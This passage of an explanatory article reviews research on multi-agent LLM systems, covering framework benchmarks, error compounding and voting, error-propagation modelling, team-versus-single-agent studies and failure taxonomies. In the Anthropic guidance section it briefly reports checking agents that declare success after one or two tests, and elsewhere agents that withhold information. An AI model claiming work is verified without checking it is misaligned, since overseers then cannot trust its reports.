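- **Leader election:** the team settles on exactly one leader.
- **Consensus:** all agents agree on one value.

Colouring and matching mostly require information from neighbours, and many patterns handled them reasonably well. These are the success rates with 100 agents, including for vertex cover.

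| Pattern | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world (local links plus a few shortcuts) | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Scale-free (a few agents with many links) | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Delaunay (links between nearby points on a plane) | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchy | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The zero may be a copying error. The paper gives exactly the same token count and running time for that matching run as for the Delaunay consensus run, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

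Consensus requires information to reach every agent, so the researchers allowed at most 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. A chain of 16 agents has a *D* of 15 and gets 31 rounds. The researchers left out chains that needed more than 40 rounds, so there are no results for long chains, such as one of 50 agents, which would need 99.

When every agent had a link to every other, teams of all sizes reached consensus in three rounds. Larger teams on the sparser graphs failed to agree even though they had more rounds. Despite its 4,950 links, the fully connected team of 100 agents used 2.6 million tokens over its three rounds, compared with 10.7 million for a small-world team that never agreed.

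The patterns differ much less in a small team. The small-world team of four also reached consensus in three rounds, which by the formula means that each agent was linked to every other. A sales team of three agents can easily connect all of them.

For leader election, the paper recommends full or nearly full connection between agents, but in its own experiment fully connected teams elected a leader only when they were very small.

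The fully connected teams most resemble AutoGen's group chat, which broadcasts every message. The results don't transfer directly to LangGraph, where agents without a direct link may still read the same shared state. The researchers excluded shared state because it would have given every agent the same information however they were linked.

### Memory and outdated facts

MAFBench also tests whether agents can use information from long texts they received earlier. With the small model gpt-oss-20b, a LangGraph agent that searched a store of past text and kept recent text in its prompt scored 44.9% on recalling facts. A LangGraph agent that only searched scored 33.2%, and CrewAI, which also relies on search, scored 21.9%. OpenAI's Agents SDK, which only repeats recent history in the prompt, scored at most 33.9%. The difference between CrewAI and the search-only LangGraph agent suggests that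 the details of a memory system matter as well as its general type.

No framework did well when a new fact replaced an old one. On questions that required combining several updated facts, none scored above 4.5%. According to Orogat and colleagues, the frameworks add facts to memory but have no built-in way to revise or remove them. A search may therefore return a fact that the agent has since corrected. Switching the LangGraph search agent to Claude Haiku 4.5 improved its understanding of long texts but not its handling of replaced facts.

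### Twenty-two frameworks on the same questions

While MAFBench varies one part at a time, Rasheed and colleagues compared whole frameworks. They gave each of 22 frameworks the same two agents, one to answer a question and one to check the answer, and ran both on GPT-5.2. The questions came from BBH (27 varied reasoning tasks), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic). They ran each question three times and averaged the results.

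The paper reports that twelve frameworks had mean accuracies between 74.6% and 75.9%, although its table lists thirteen in that range. LangGraph had the lowest accuracy in that group, at 74.6%, and CrewAI was just below it at 71.1%. AutoGen scored 39.9%. CAMEL completed only the science questions and answered 8.75% of them correctly.

It isn't surprising that so many frameworks scored alike, since they sent the same instructions to the same model and a single call can answer any of these questions. The study didn't compare the frameworks with a direct call to the model, so it doesn't show whether the second agent improved the answers. The questions also don't test what frameworks are for, such as dividing a long job between agents or recovering when a tool fails.

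The arithmetic scores are also hard to believe. All thirteen frameworks scored about 44% on GSM8K with GPT-5.2, but the much weaker gpt-4o-mini scored 86.5% on it in MAFBench without a plan. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that frameworks inherit the model's weakness in mathematics. A scoring fault seems more likely, since it would affect every framework equally. Without the arithmetic questions, the thirteen frameworks would average about 90% to 92%.

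The failed runs are more informative than the averages. Besides its 11-day run on BBH, CAMEL ran for about three days on the arithmetic questions without finishing. It kept building contexts that were too large for the model and then splitting or shortening them, so it made many calls but produced few answers. The conversations that used up AutoGen's quota couldn't have occurred in MAFBench's overhead test, which needs only a single call.

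A low cap on the number of messages might have prevented AutoGen's problem. If so, the test result is useful but reflects one choice of stopping rule, not a fixed property of AutoGen.

Upsonic's prompts kept growing as it retried, but the reported token count is still far too low to explain its bill of $1,434 for one day. The paper reports about 4.78 million tokens for that day, which would have cost less than $9 at the rate of the study's other runs. At that rate, the bill corresponds to roughly 800 million tokens. The study's logs didn't record tokens for failed calls, which may explain the gap. If so, a developer who watched only those logs would have missed nearly all of the spending.

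### One agent in several frameworks

A framework can also change results through text the developer didn't write. In *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) describe an Oracle format for defining an agent once and running it in different libraries. They ran identical definitions in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Oracle's own WayFlow. The table shows three of their tests beside the mean accuracies from the 22-framework study.

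| Test and model | AutoGen | CrewAI | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions, two agents, GPT-5.2 | 39.9% | 71.1% | 74.6% |
| Factual questions with web search, GPT-4.1 mini | 67.9% | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| Database queries, GPT-4.1 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| Customer-service conversations, GPT-4.1 | 73.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGen ranks first on customer service but last on reasoning and web search. CrewAI is the best at web search and the worst at customer service. A ranking from any one of these tests would therefore mislead a developer with a different task. The order also depends on the model, as LangGraph had a small lead over AutoGen on customer service when both used GPT-4.1 mini.

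The frameworks scored almost the same on database queries, which take only a few steps. They differed more on customer service, where a conversation takes many steps and small differences have more chances to add up. Amini and colleagues attribute the differences on customer service to the instructions each framework adds to the developer's prompt and to how it asks the model to use tools. They say CrewAI's design suits single tasks better than conversations. CrewAI was the slowest, at about 12 seconds per database query compared with 6 to 7 for the others.

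In the conversations, agents with moderate average success rates were also unreliable over repeated attempts. With GPT-4.1, CrewAI's agent succeeded in 62.5% of single attempts, but its chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts was only 38.6%. AutoGen's figures were 73.5% and 52.6%.

These tests used one agent at a time, so they don't measure delegation or handoffs. An adapter translates the common definition for each framework, so a low score could result from a poor translation instead of a poor framework. The added instructions can also change between versions, so an upgrade could shift a customer-service agent's success rate even if the developer hadn't changed the prompt.

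## How errors grow in a team, in theory and in comparisons with a single agent

Each additional agent in a team can introduce mistakes, but it can also catch them if it reviews other agents' work. Simple probability shows how large each effect can be. Experiments show the net effect on actual tasks, although few give the team and the single agent the same resources.

### Compounding, checking and voting

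Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 95%, a three-step job succeeds 86% of the time and a 20-step job only 36%. Small improvements per step matter a lot on long jobs. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that with 99% accuracy per step, success takes 100 steps to fall to about the same level (36.6%).

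Real runs can do better than this because many mistakes are harmless, or worse because a wrong figure early in a conversation stays in the context window and can mislead every later step.

If a checker reviews every step and repairs a share *c* of the mistakes, each step is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). A checker that repairs 80% of mistakes cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, and the 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%. These figures assume that the checker never spoils correct work. If it spoiled 2% of correct outputs, the success rate would drop to about 56%, and if it spoiled more than about 4.2%, the team would do better without it.

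The value of *c* also depends on the kind of mistake. The editor in the sales team might correct 80% of grammatical errors but restore none of the missing regions, because it never received the researcher's note.

With voting, several agents do the same step and the program keeps the majority answer. For five independent voters, each wrong 5% of the time, the probability that at least three are wrong is

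10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. On this calculation, five weak models beat one model that is wrong only 1% of the time, at the price of five calls per step.

The program also has to decide which answers count as the same. The system that Patel and colleagues built at the AI company Lyzr converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose lists are similar enough. This groups "$5M" with "$5,000,000", but it might also group "sales rose 4%" with "sales rose 4%, excluding the North". A language model picks the final answer from the winning group, so the vote would not determine which of those two sales claims reaches the report.

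### Shared models and shared evidence

The 0.12% figure holds only if the voters' errors are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that. In the earlier customer-service test, CrewAI's agent succeeded in 62.5% of single attempts and in all four attempts 38.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.625⁴, or about 15%. The agent must have handled some conversations reliably and failed others repeatedly. Voting does little for the conversations it repeatedly fails, because most of the voters are wrong.

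Patel and colleagues measured how strongly voters' errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the voters are always right or wrong together. Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.42. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced it to 0.18, and using models from different companies reduced it to about 0.08. In their formula, all voters share one outcome with probability *ρ* and otherwise err independently, so the majority of five voters, each with a 5% error rate, is wrong with probability (1 − *ρ*) × 0.116% + *ρ* × 5%.

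| Correlation between voters (*ρ*) | Error rate of five voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.08 (different model families) | 0.5% |
| 0.18 (same model, higher temperature) | 1.0% |
| 0.42 (same model) | 2.2% |

Voting still lowers the error rate in every row, since one voter alone is wrong 5% of the time. But adding voters can't bring the rate below *ρ* × 5%, which is 0.4% for a correlation of 0.08, or 4,000 errors per million steps. Patel and colleagues nevertheless report 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 voters drawn from three model families, and they state that voting can reach this level with a correlation as high as 0.99. That claim contradicts their own formula, under which 13 voters would need a correlation below about 0.00005.

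Using different models doesn't help when they all read the same faulty source. Five researcher agents that query a sales table without the North will all agree on 4%. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured this effect on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran six kinds of team, including a chain, a hierarchy, a debate and a vote, on three of Alibaba's Qwen models. Mean accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when they put a factual error into the agents' shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when they gave the error to only one agent.

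The damage also depended on how the agents were connected. On Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest of the three models, the team with many cross-links between agents fell from 38% to 8% under the shared error, while the team with a feedback loop fell from 34% to 28%.

### Predicting how far an error will spread

Yu and colleagues developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to predict such differences from the behaviour of individual agents. The method starts by running each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucination (invented content), unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

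From these scores, the researchers fit two matrices for each agent *v*:

*x*ᵥ(in) = *A*ᵥ*f*ᵥ and *x*ᵥ(out) = *M*ᵥ*x*ᵥ(in).

Here *f*ᵥ lists the changes in everything that reaches the agent, from the original source and from other agents' messages. *A*ᵥ describes how those changes combine in the agent's input, and *M*ᵥ how the agent responds. To predict the effect on a new question, REPA needs only the size of the change at the source. It multiplies the matrices along each path through the team and adds the results.

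With only one type of error, each matrix is a single number. Suppose an error changes the researcher's note by 0.5, the writer passes on 80% of a change and the editor passes on 50%. The predicted change in the final report is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A factor above one means the agent amplifies errors. The full matrices can also represent an agent that turns a factual error in its input into invented content in its output.

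The researchers compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the change in the final answer from the change at the source and ignores the agents in between. They used each method to rank the test conditions by how strongly the final answer would respond, then compared that ranking with the measured one. The average correlation was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for the regression, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. REPA did better on all three models, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, against 0.36 to 0.58 for the regression.

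REPA improved much less on the regression when predicting the size of a change. Its average error was about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the regression, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rank correlation varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. The method is therefore better suited to ranking designs by fragility than to estimating how often one will fail, especially since a large change in the text doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

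The scores come from a language model. In a separate check, its scores for factual errors agreed well with those of two stronger models (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and its scores for hallucination agreed less well (0.60). Yu and colleagues caution that this check doesn't validate the older scores behind the 0.84 result.

REPA was still useful for choosing where to intervene. The researchers disabled an agent's function in several teams, which left accuracy at about 17%, and then restored only one agent's prompt. When they selected that agent using REPA, accuracy rose to 31%, almost the 32% of the undamaged teams. In another test, they gave retrieved evidence to one agent selected using REPA, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. To do the same, a developer would need about 100 paired measurements per agent, and probably new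 ones after changing a model or a prompt.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

REPA compares teams with one another, but a developer first needs to know whether to use a team at all. Most comparisons with a single agent have a flaw that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe, drawing on work by Ao and colleagues. If a team has more tools, retrieved text or room to write than the single agent, any gain may come from the extra information instead of the division of labour. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five arrangements on 100 prediction-market questions, keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same but letting total computation vary. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

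*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt at a controlled comparison. The study gave the same tools and prompts to a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a manager, while the agents in a decentralised team debate as equals. A hybrid team has a manager but also lets workers message each other. The study tested 260 combinations of setup, model and benchmark, with up to nine models on six benchmarks. The newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

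| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a manager | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

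The changes are relative. For example, using a manager raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%. The software and command-line results are less certain because they come from only 20 problems per combination.

The traces suggest why finance and planning differ so much. On a finance question, one worker could read news and regulatory material, another company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations, after which the manager combined their findings. A single agent searched these sources one after another and didn't get as far. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and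 every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. The threshold is approximate, however. On the office tasks, debating teams did 5.6% better than a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The statistical term behind the rule was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for similarities between results on the same benchmark. If the pattern holds, teams should help on fewer tasks as models improve.

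In teams with a manager, the quality of the workers seems to matter more than the quality of the manager. On web research, teams with strong workers and a weak manager outperformed teams with a strong manager and weak workers in all three model families.

### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a manager amplify them 4.4 times. They derive these figures from tokens in the traces, as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures can't be read as ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed on 53% of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. The study also divides each team's failure rate by the single agent's, and this ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the same paper give slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 for debating teams to 1.18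 for independent ones.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a theorem about *n* agents that each do one part of a job and are equally likely to fail. If any surviving error ruins the result, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. By the same reasoning, a manager that catches a share *d* of the errors lowers this limit to *n*(1 − *d*) times. The paper cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 beside this theorem, but they measure extra work rather than failure rates.

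The study offers better evidence that managers catch mistakes. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, agents working alone left out information they had already established. The rate was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in teams with a manager. The missing sales region is this kind of error.

It is unclear whether the teams had the same token budget as the single agent. Kim and colleagues say that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report an overhead of 58% to 515% for teams, which they interpret as 1.6 to 6.2 times the tokens. Those percentages exactly match the increase in turns, from 7.2 for the single agent to between 11.4 and 44.3 for the teams, so they may not measure tokens. However, the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as teams with a manager, at nearly the same success rate, which implies that those teams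 used about three times as many tokens. Extra tokens could then explain part of the gain in finance, but not the losses in planning.

### One agent playing every role

A team differs from a single call by dividing the job into steps and giving those steps to separate agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the separate agents are necessary. They took teams whose agents all ran on the same model and replaced each team with one agent that played every role in a single conversation. For each step, the program added the relevant role's instructions to the end of the conversation and called the model again.

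Given the same text and settings, a model produces the same distribution of outputs whether the developer calls them the work of one agent or several. Dividing work among agents therefore matters only when it changes what the model reads. It did in these experiments, because the single agent kept the whole conversation while separate agents received only what the program passed to them.

The results below use gpt-4o-mini and teams that an automatic search program called AFlow had designed. Scores are out of 100.

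| Test | One plain call | Team | One agent in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| DROP (reading and calculation) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

A single agent doing all the steps kept most of the gain over a plain call, so the gain came mainly from dividing the task into steps. The exception was HotpotQA, where the single agent did worse than a plain call. When the researchers' own program, OneFlow, designed the teams, the single agent matched or slightly beat the team on all six tests.

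Xu and colleagues reported costs, though they didn't give the team and the single agent equal token budgets. On HotpotQA, the AFlow team cost $1.44 and the single agent $0.53. The saving comes from caching, in which the model reuses its earlier processing of a text. For gpt-4o-mini, the researchers estimated the saving from an ideal cache. They measured the effect of caching directly on Qwen-3 8B, a small open model. In that test, the single agent read more tokens than the team (3,269 against 2,302 per problem) but took about the same time.

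These tasks were short and fit easily into one context window, so the results don't show that one agent could replace a team on a job that involves reading hundreds of documents. A single agent playing every role also can't combine the strengths of different models, although in a pilot test, a team that mixed gpt-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly scored no higher than the better of the two single-model teams.

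### Anthropic's and Cognition's experience

Two companies that build agents drew seemingly opposite conclusions about multi-agent systems in June 2025. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question among several search agents and combines their findings. The search agents work in parallel, each with its own context window, so together they can read far more than one agent could. In Anthropic's internal tests, where a language model scored the answers, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

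The comparison didn't give the team and the single agent equal token budgets. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a team is a practical way to use more tokens on research, but weak evidence that it uses them more efficiently. At the time, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams.

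Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* the same month. Its central example, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent builds a background in the style of Super Mario, another builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game, and a third has to combine the mismatched pieces. Giving both agents the original request doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes decisions about style or behaviour that the other can't see. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* quotes Cognition's claim that using several collaborating agents in 2025 "only results in fragile systems".

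In a session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Cognition's Walden Yan said the remedy is for a subagent to see everything the main agent has seen, including its past actions. Even then, agents that write code in parallel may choose different styles or interfaces, or write the same function twice.

The difference between search and coding explains much of the disagreement. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that Anthropic's search agents don't change a shared environment, whereas coding agents edit the same repository and can interfere with each other. If two search agents reach different conclusions, the lead agent can compare them, but coding agents that make different assumptions may produce code that doesn't run.

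Both companies have since moderated their positions. On 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had added a few specific multi-agent designs to Devin. Cognition now thinks a narrower class of teams works as long as "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes changes at a time. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists the designs as a coding agent with a separate reviewer, a small, fast model that consults a larger one on difficult points, and hierarchical delegation.

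Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide, recommends starting with one agent. Anthropic has seen developers spend months on elaborate teams and then get equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. In its tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. Anthropic now reserves teams for work that would fill one context window with irrelevant material, has independent parts, or needs separate sets of tools or instructions.

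The same guide advises against dividing a job by type of work. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens for coordination than for the work. Anthropic prefers to give one agent all the work that needs the same context, so the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. It makes an exception for a checking agent that can test the result without knowing how it was produced. This agent may still declare success after one or two tests, so its instructions have to require the full set.

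Anthropic and Cognition now agree that one agent should make closely connected decisions, and that other agents can help by searching for information or reviewing the result. They still disagree about whether agents should write in parallel. Anthropic accepts this for separate components with an agreed interface, while Cognition wants only one agent to make changes at a time. Neither has published a comparison with equal budgets that would settle the disagreement.

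Splitting the sales report among a researcher, a writer and an editor would be a poor choice under either company's advice. The agent that queries the database should also write the paragraph, because it has the exclusion in its context window. A second agent could then check the finished paragraph against the database.

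## What went wrong in annotated records of failed runs

Researchers collect traces of failed runs and label the faults in them to find out what went wrong, because comparing a team with a single agent shows only which did better. Many use the labels of the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which is based on teams that write software, solve problems or operate apps. A newer study, from October 2026, covers agents that discuss a question until they agree on an answer.

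### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built MAST by having expert annotators read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The annotators started without a fixed list, described each fault, grouped similar ones and kept reading until new traces added no new kinds. To test the definitions, three annotators labelled the same traces independently, compared their results and revised the wording. Over four rounds, the list went from 18 failure modes to 14, and agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

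The published data for this test cover only 19 traces. The annotators had also settled earlier disagreements together, so people working only from the written definitions would probably agree less.

A language model then labelled all 1,642 traces, with a kappa of 0.77 against human labels. The traces come from seven systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT mainly write software, HyperAgent fixes faults in existing code, and AppWorld's agents operate simulated phone and email apps. AG2 mostly solves maths problems, while Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. Most ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are weak by current standards.

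CrewAI, LangGraph and CAMEL aren't on the list, so MAST's figures don't cover them. Some later papers get this wrong; Patel and colleagues, for example, name CrewAI among the seven.

These are the 14 modes and their shares in the latest version of the paper.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | The result breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
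| System design | Disobeying the role | An agent does something outside its own job | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| System design | Lost history | An agent continues as if recent messages didn't exist | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of when to stop | The team carries on after it should have ended | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no reason | 2.2% |
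| Misalignment between agents | No request for clarification | An agent guesses when its instructions are unclear | 6.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another needs | 0.85% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
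| Misalignment between agents | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one step and takes another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but gets the answer wrong | 9.1% |

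By group, design accounts for 44.2% of the labels, misalignment for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%.

In one trace, a user asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4". The finished program required pairs of board coordinates instead, a failure to follow the task. ChatDev's reviewers also passed a chess program that compiled but broke during play, because they had checked the code without testing it against the rules of chess.

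In one AppWorld trace, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in and supplied an email address as the username. The phone agent had access to documentation that specified a phone number instead, but it didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask why the login had failed, and the two agents repeated the attempt until the task failed. An annotator could reasonably apply three labels: withheld information, a missing request for clarification, and repeated steps.

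Most of the modes grouped under "misalignment between agents" can also occur in an agent working alone. The largest, reasoning–action mismatch, occurs when an agent doesn't follow its own plan. Only withheld information and ignored input clearly require a second agent, and together they account for 2.75% of the labels. The share of faults caused by passing work between agents may therefore be much lower than 32.3%, though omissions like the missing sales region are harder for an annotator to spot than repeated steps.

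The label "system design" is also an interpretation. When a team of agents breaks a requirement, the cause may be a badly written prompt or a model that failed to follow a good one.

### Repairs to ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues changed two of the systems to test whether the labels could help identify useful repairs. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. The first repair changed only the prompts, so that senior agents alone could end a conversation and reviewers had to consider unusual cases. The second changed the workflow into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

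For AG2, the researchers first added a verification section to the prompt. They then tried a new team with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, where only the verifier could end the conversation.

| System and test | Original | New prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, school maths | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
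| AG2 with GPT-4o, school maths | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

ChatDev's new workflow produced the largest gain, 15.6 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 32 tasks, on which that gain would be five more working programs. The repaired team still failed on most tasks. In AG2, a dedicated verifier did no better than a paragraph about verification in the prompt, and with GPT-4 the verifier's small gain over the original could be due to chance.

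These trials are better evidence about causes than the labels are, because the researchers changed something and measured the outcome. But each repair changed several things at once, so the trials don't show which change mattered.

### How discussions settle on a wrong answer

MAST's traces mix many kinds of work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers only discussions. Three, five or seven agents first answered a question separately and stated how confident they were. In each later round, they read one another's answers, reasons and confidence, and could change their own. A discussion ended when all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the answer. Some teams instead had a supervisor that asked questions and gave guidance between rounds.

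The agents ran on open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. They worked on eight datasets covering medicine, finance, ethics, code, general knowledge and questions that combine several facts. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers classified the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

A small language model summarised why each run had failed, proposed tags for the faults and sorted them into six categories. As a check, three people annotated 200 of the runs. They first described the faults without seeing the categories, and 93.4% of the faults they described fitted one of the detailed labels.

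The most common category was failure to recover, which appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs. In these cases, the team didn't detect or repair an error, or lost a better answer that one of its agents had proposed. Failures of consensus, in which the team settled on its answer in a flawed way, appeared in 83.4%.

Premature consensus is the most common of these. Agents agree too early, or follow the majority, without checking the answer for themselves. Suppose two of three agents examining sales data answer that sales rose 4%, and the third points out that the figure leaves out the North. If the third then adopts the others' answer because they are the majority, the team has reached consensus without any new evidence.

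The same example contains a suppressed minority answer, since the one agent that was right didn't change the result. Across the six datasets where Pitre and colleagues tracked this, the team overrode a correct minority in 13.5% of discussions and adopted its answer in 5.8%. Larger teams did worse. Teams of three overrode a correct minority in 11.4% of discussions and adopted its answer in 7.9%, while for teams of seven the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. When a minority was right, it therefore prevailed about two times in five in teams of three and one time in eight in teams of seven.

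Voting relies on agents making independent errors. Their errors can be independent only in the first round, if at all, because after that each agent has read the others' answers. Newly observed errors peaked in the second round, when the agents could first influence each other.

In persistent wrong framing, the team keeps working from a misreading of the question after someone has corrected it. For example, the sales agents may take "last year" to mean the financial year, acknowledge one agent's objection that the request was for the calendar year, and still continue with the same table. This label applied to 62.1% of the failed runs, and premature consensus to 59.6%.

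The agents' stated confidence was little help in finding such cases. It rose by about 10 percentage points between the first and last rounds of failed discussions, twice as much as in successful ones. By the last round, agents reported 89% confidence on average in the failed discussions and 93% in the successful ones.

### Errors in runs that succeed

A fault that appears in most failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. To check, Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 successful discussions without telling it how they had ended. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of the discussions, and an average of 2.4 errors per discussion.

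The last column of this table covers failed runs from the same six datasets as the successful ones, weighted to match their mix of questions.

| Fault | All 3,211 failed runs | 500 successful runs | Comparable failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 94.9% | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 83.4% | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 53.0% | 14% | 53% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 44.5% | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
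| Communication | 14.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 62.1% | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 59.6% | 20% | 71% |

Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were equally common in successful and unsuccessful teams. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams recover from their mistakes.

That contrast may be overstated, for two reasons. The model that labelled the failed runs was told they had failed and had to explain why, whereas the one that labelled the successful runs could return an empty list. The labels are also partly defined by the outcome. A team that ends with the right answer has usually recovered from its errors, almost by definition, while a team that ends with the wrong answer after an agent proposed the right one has failed to recover.

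A smaller comparison in the same paper avoids most of this and gives quite a different result. It used 152 questions that teams had answered correctly in one discussion and wrongly in another. A model that didn't know the outcomes labelled all 304 discussions, using definitions that don't refer to the correct answer. It found premature consensus in 134 of them and unresolved disagreement in 136 of 303, and both were about as common in the correct discussions as in the wrong ones. Premature consensus may therefore do harm in these teams only when the majority is wrong. The smaller comparison didn't include persistent wrong framing, which has the largest contrast in the table.

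*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,048 of MAST's traces and 780 from web research for local errors that didn't decide the outcome by themselves. Such errors appeared in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. Both rates are well below the 91.2% that Pitre and colleagues found, but the two studies used different definitions, tasks and labelling models, so the difference doesn't show that one kind of team is more reliable.

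Huang and colleagues also recorded what happened after each error. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. A manager stepped in for 9.8%, and another worker repaired the error in only 1.4%. Many of the rest were trivial, but 17.6% went uncorrected into later work. Agents in these traces rarely caught each other's mistakes without a manager, although the case for teams depends partly on their doing so.

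### Roles, managers and evidence

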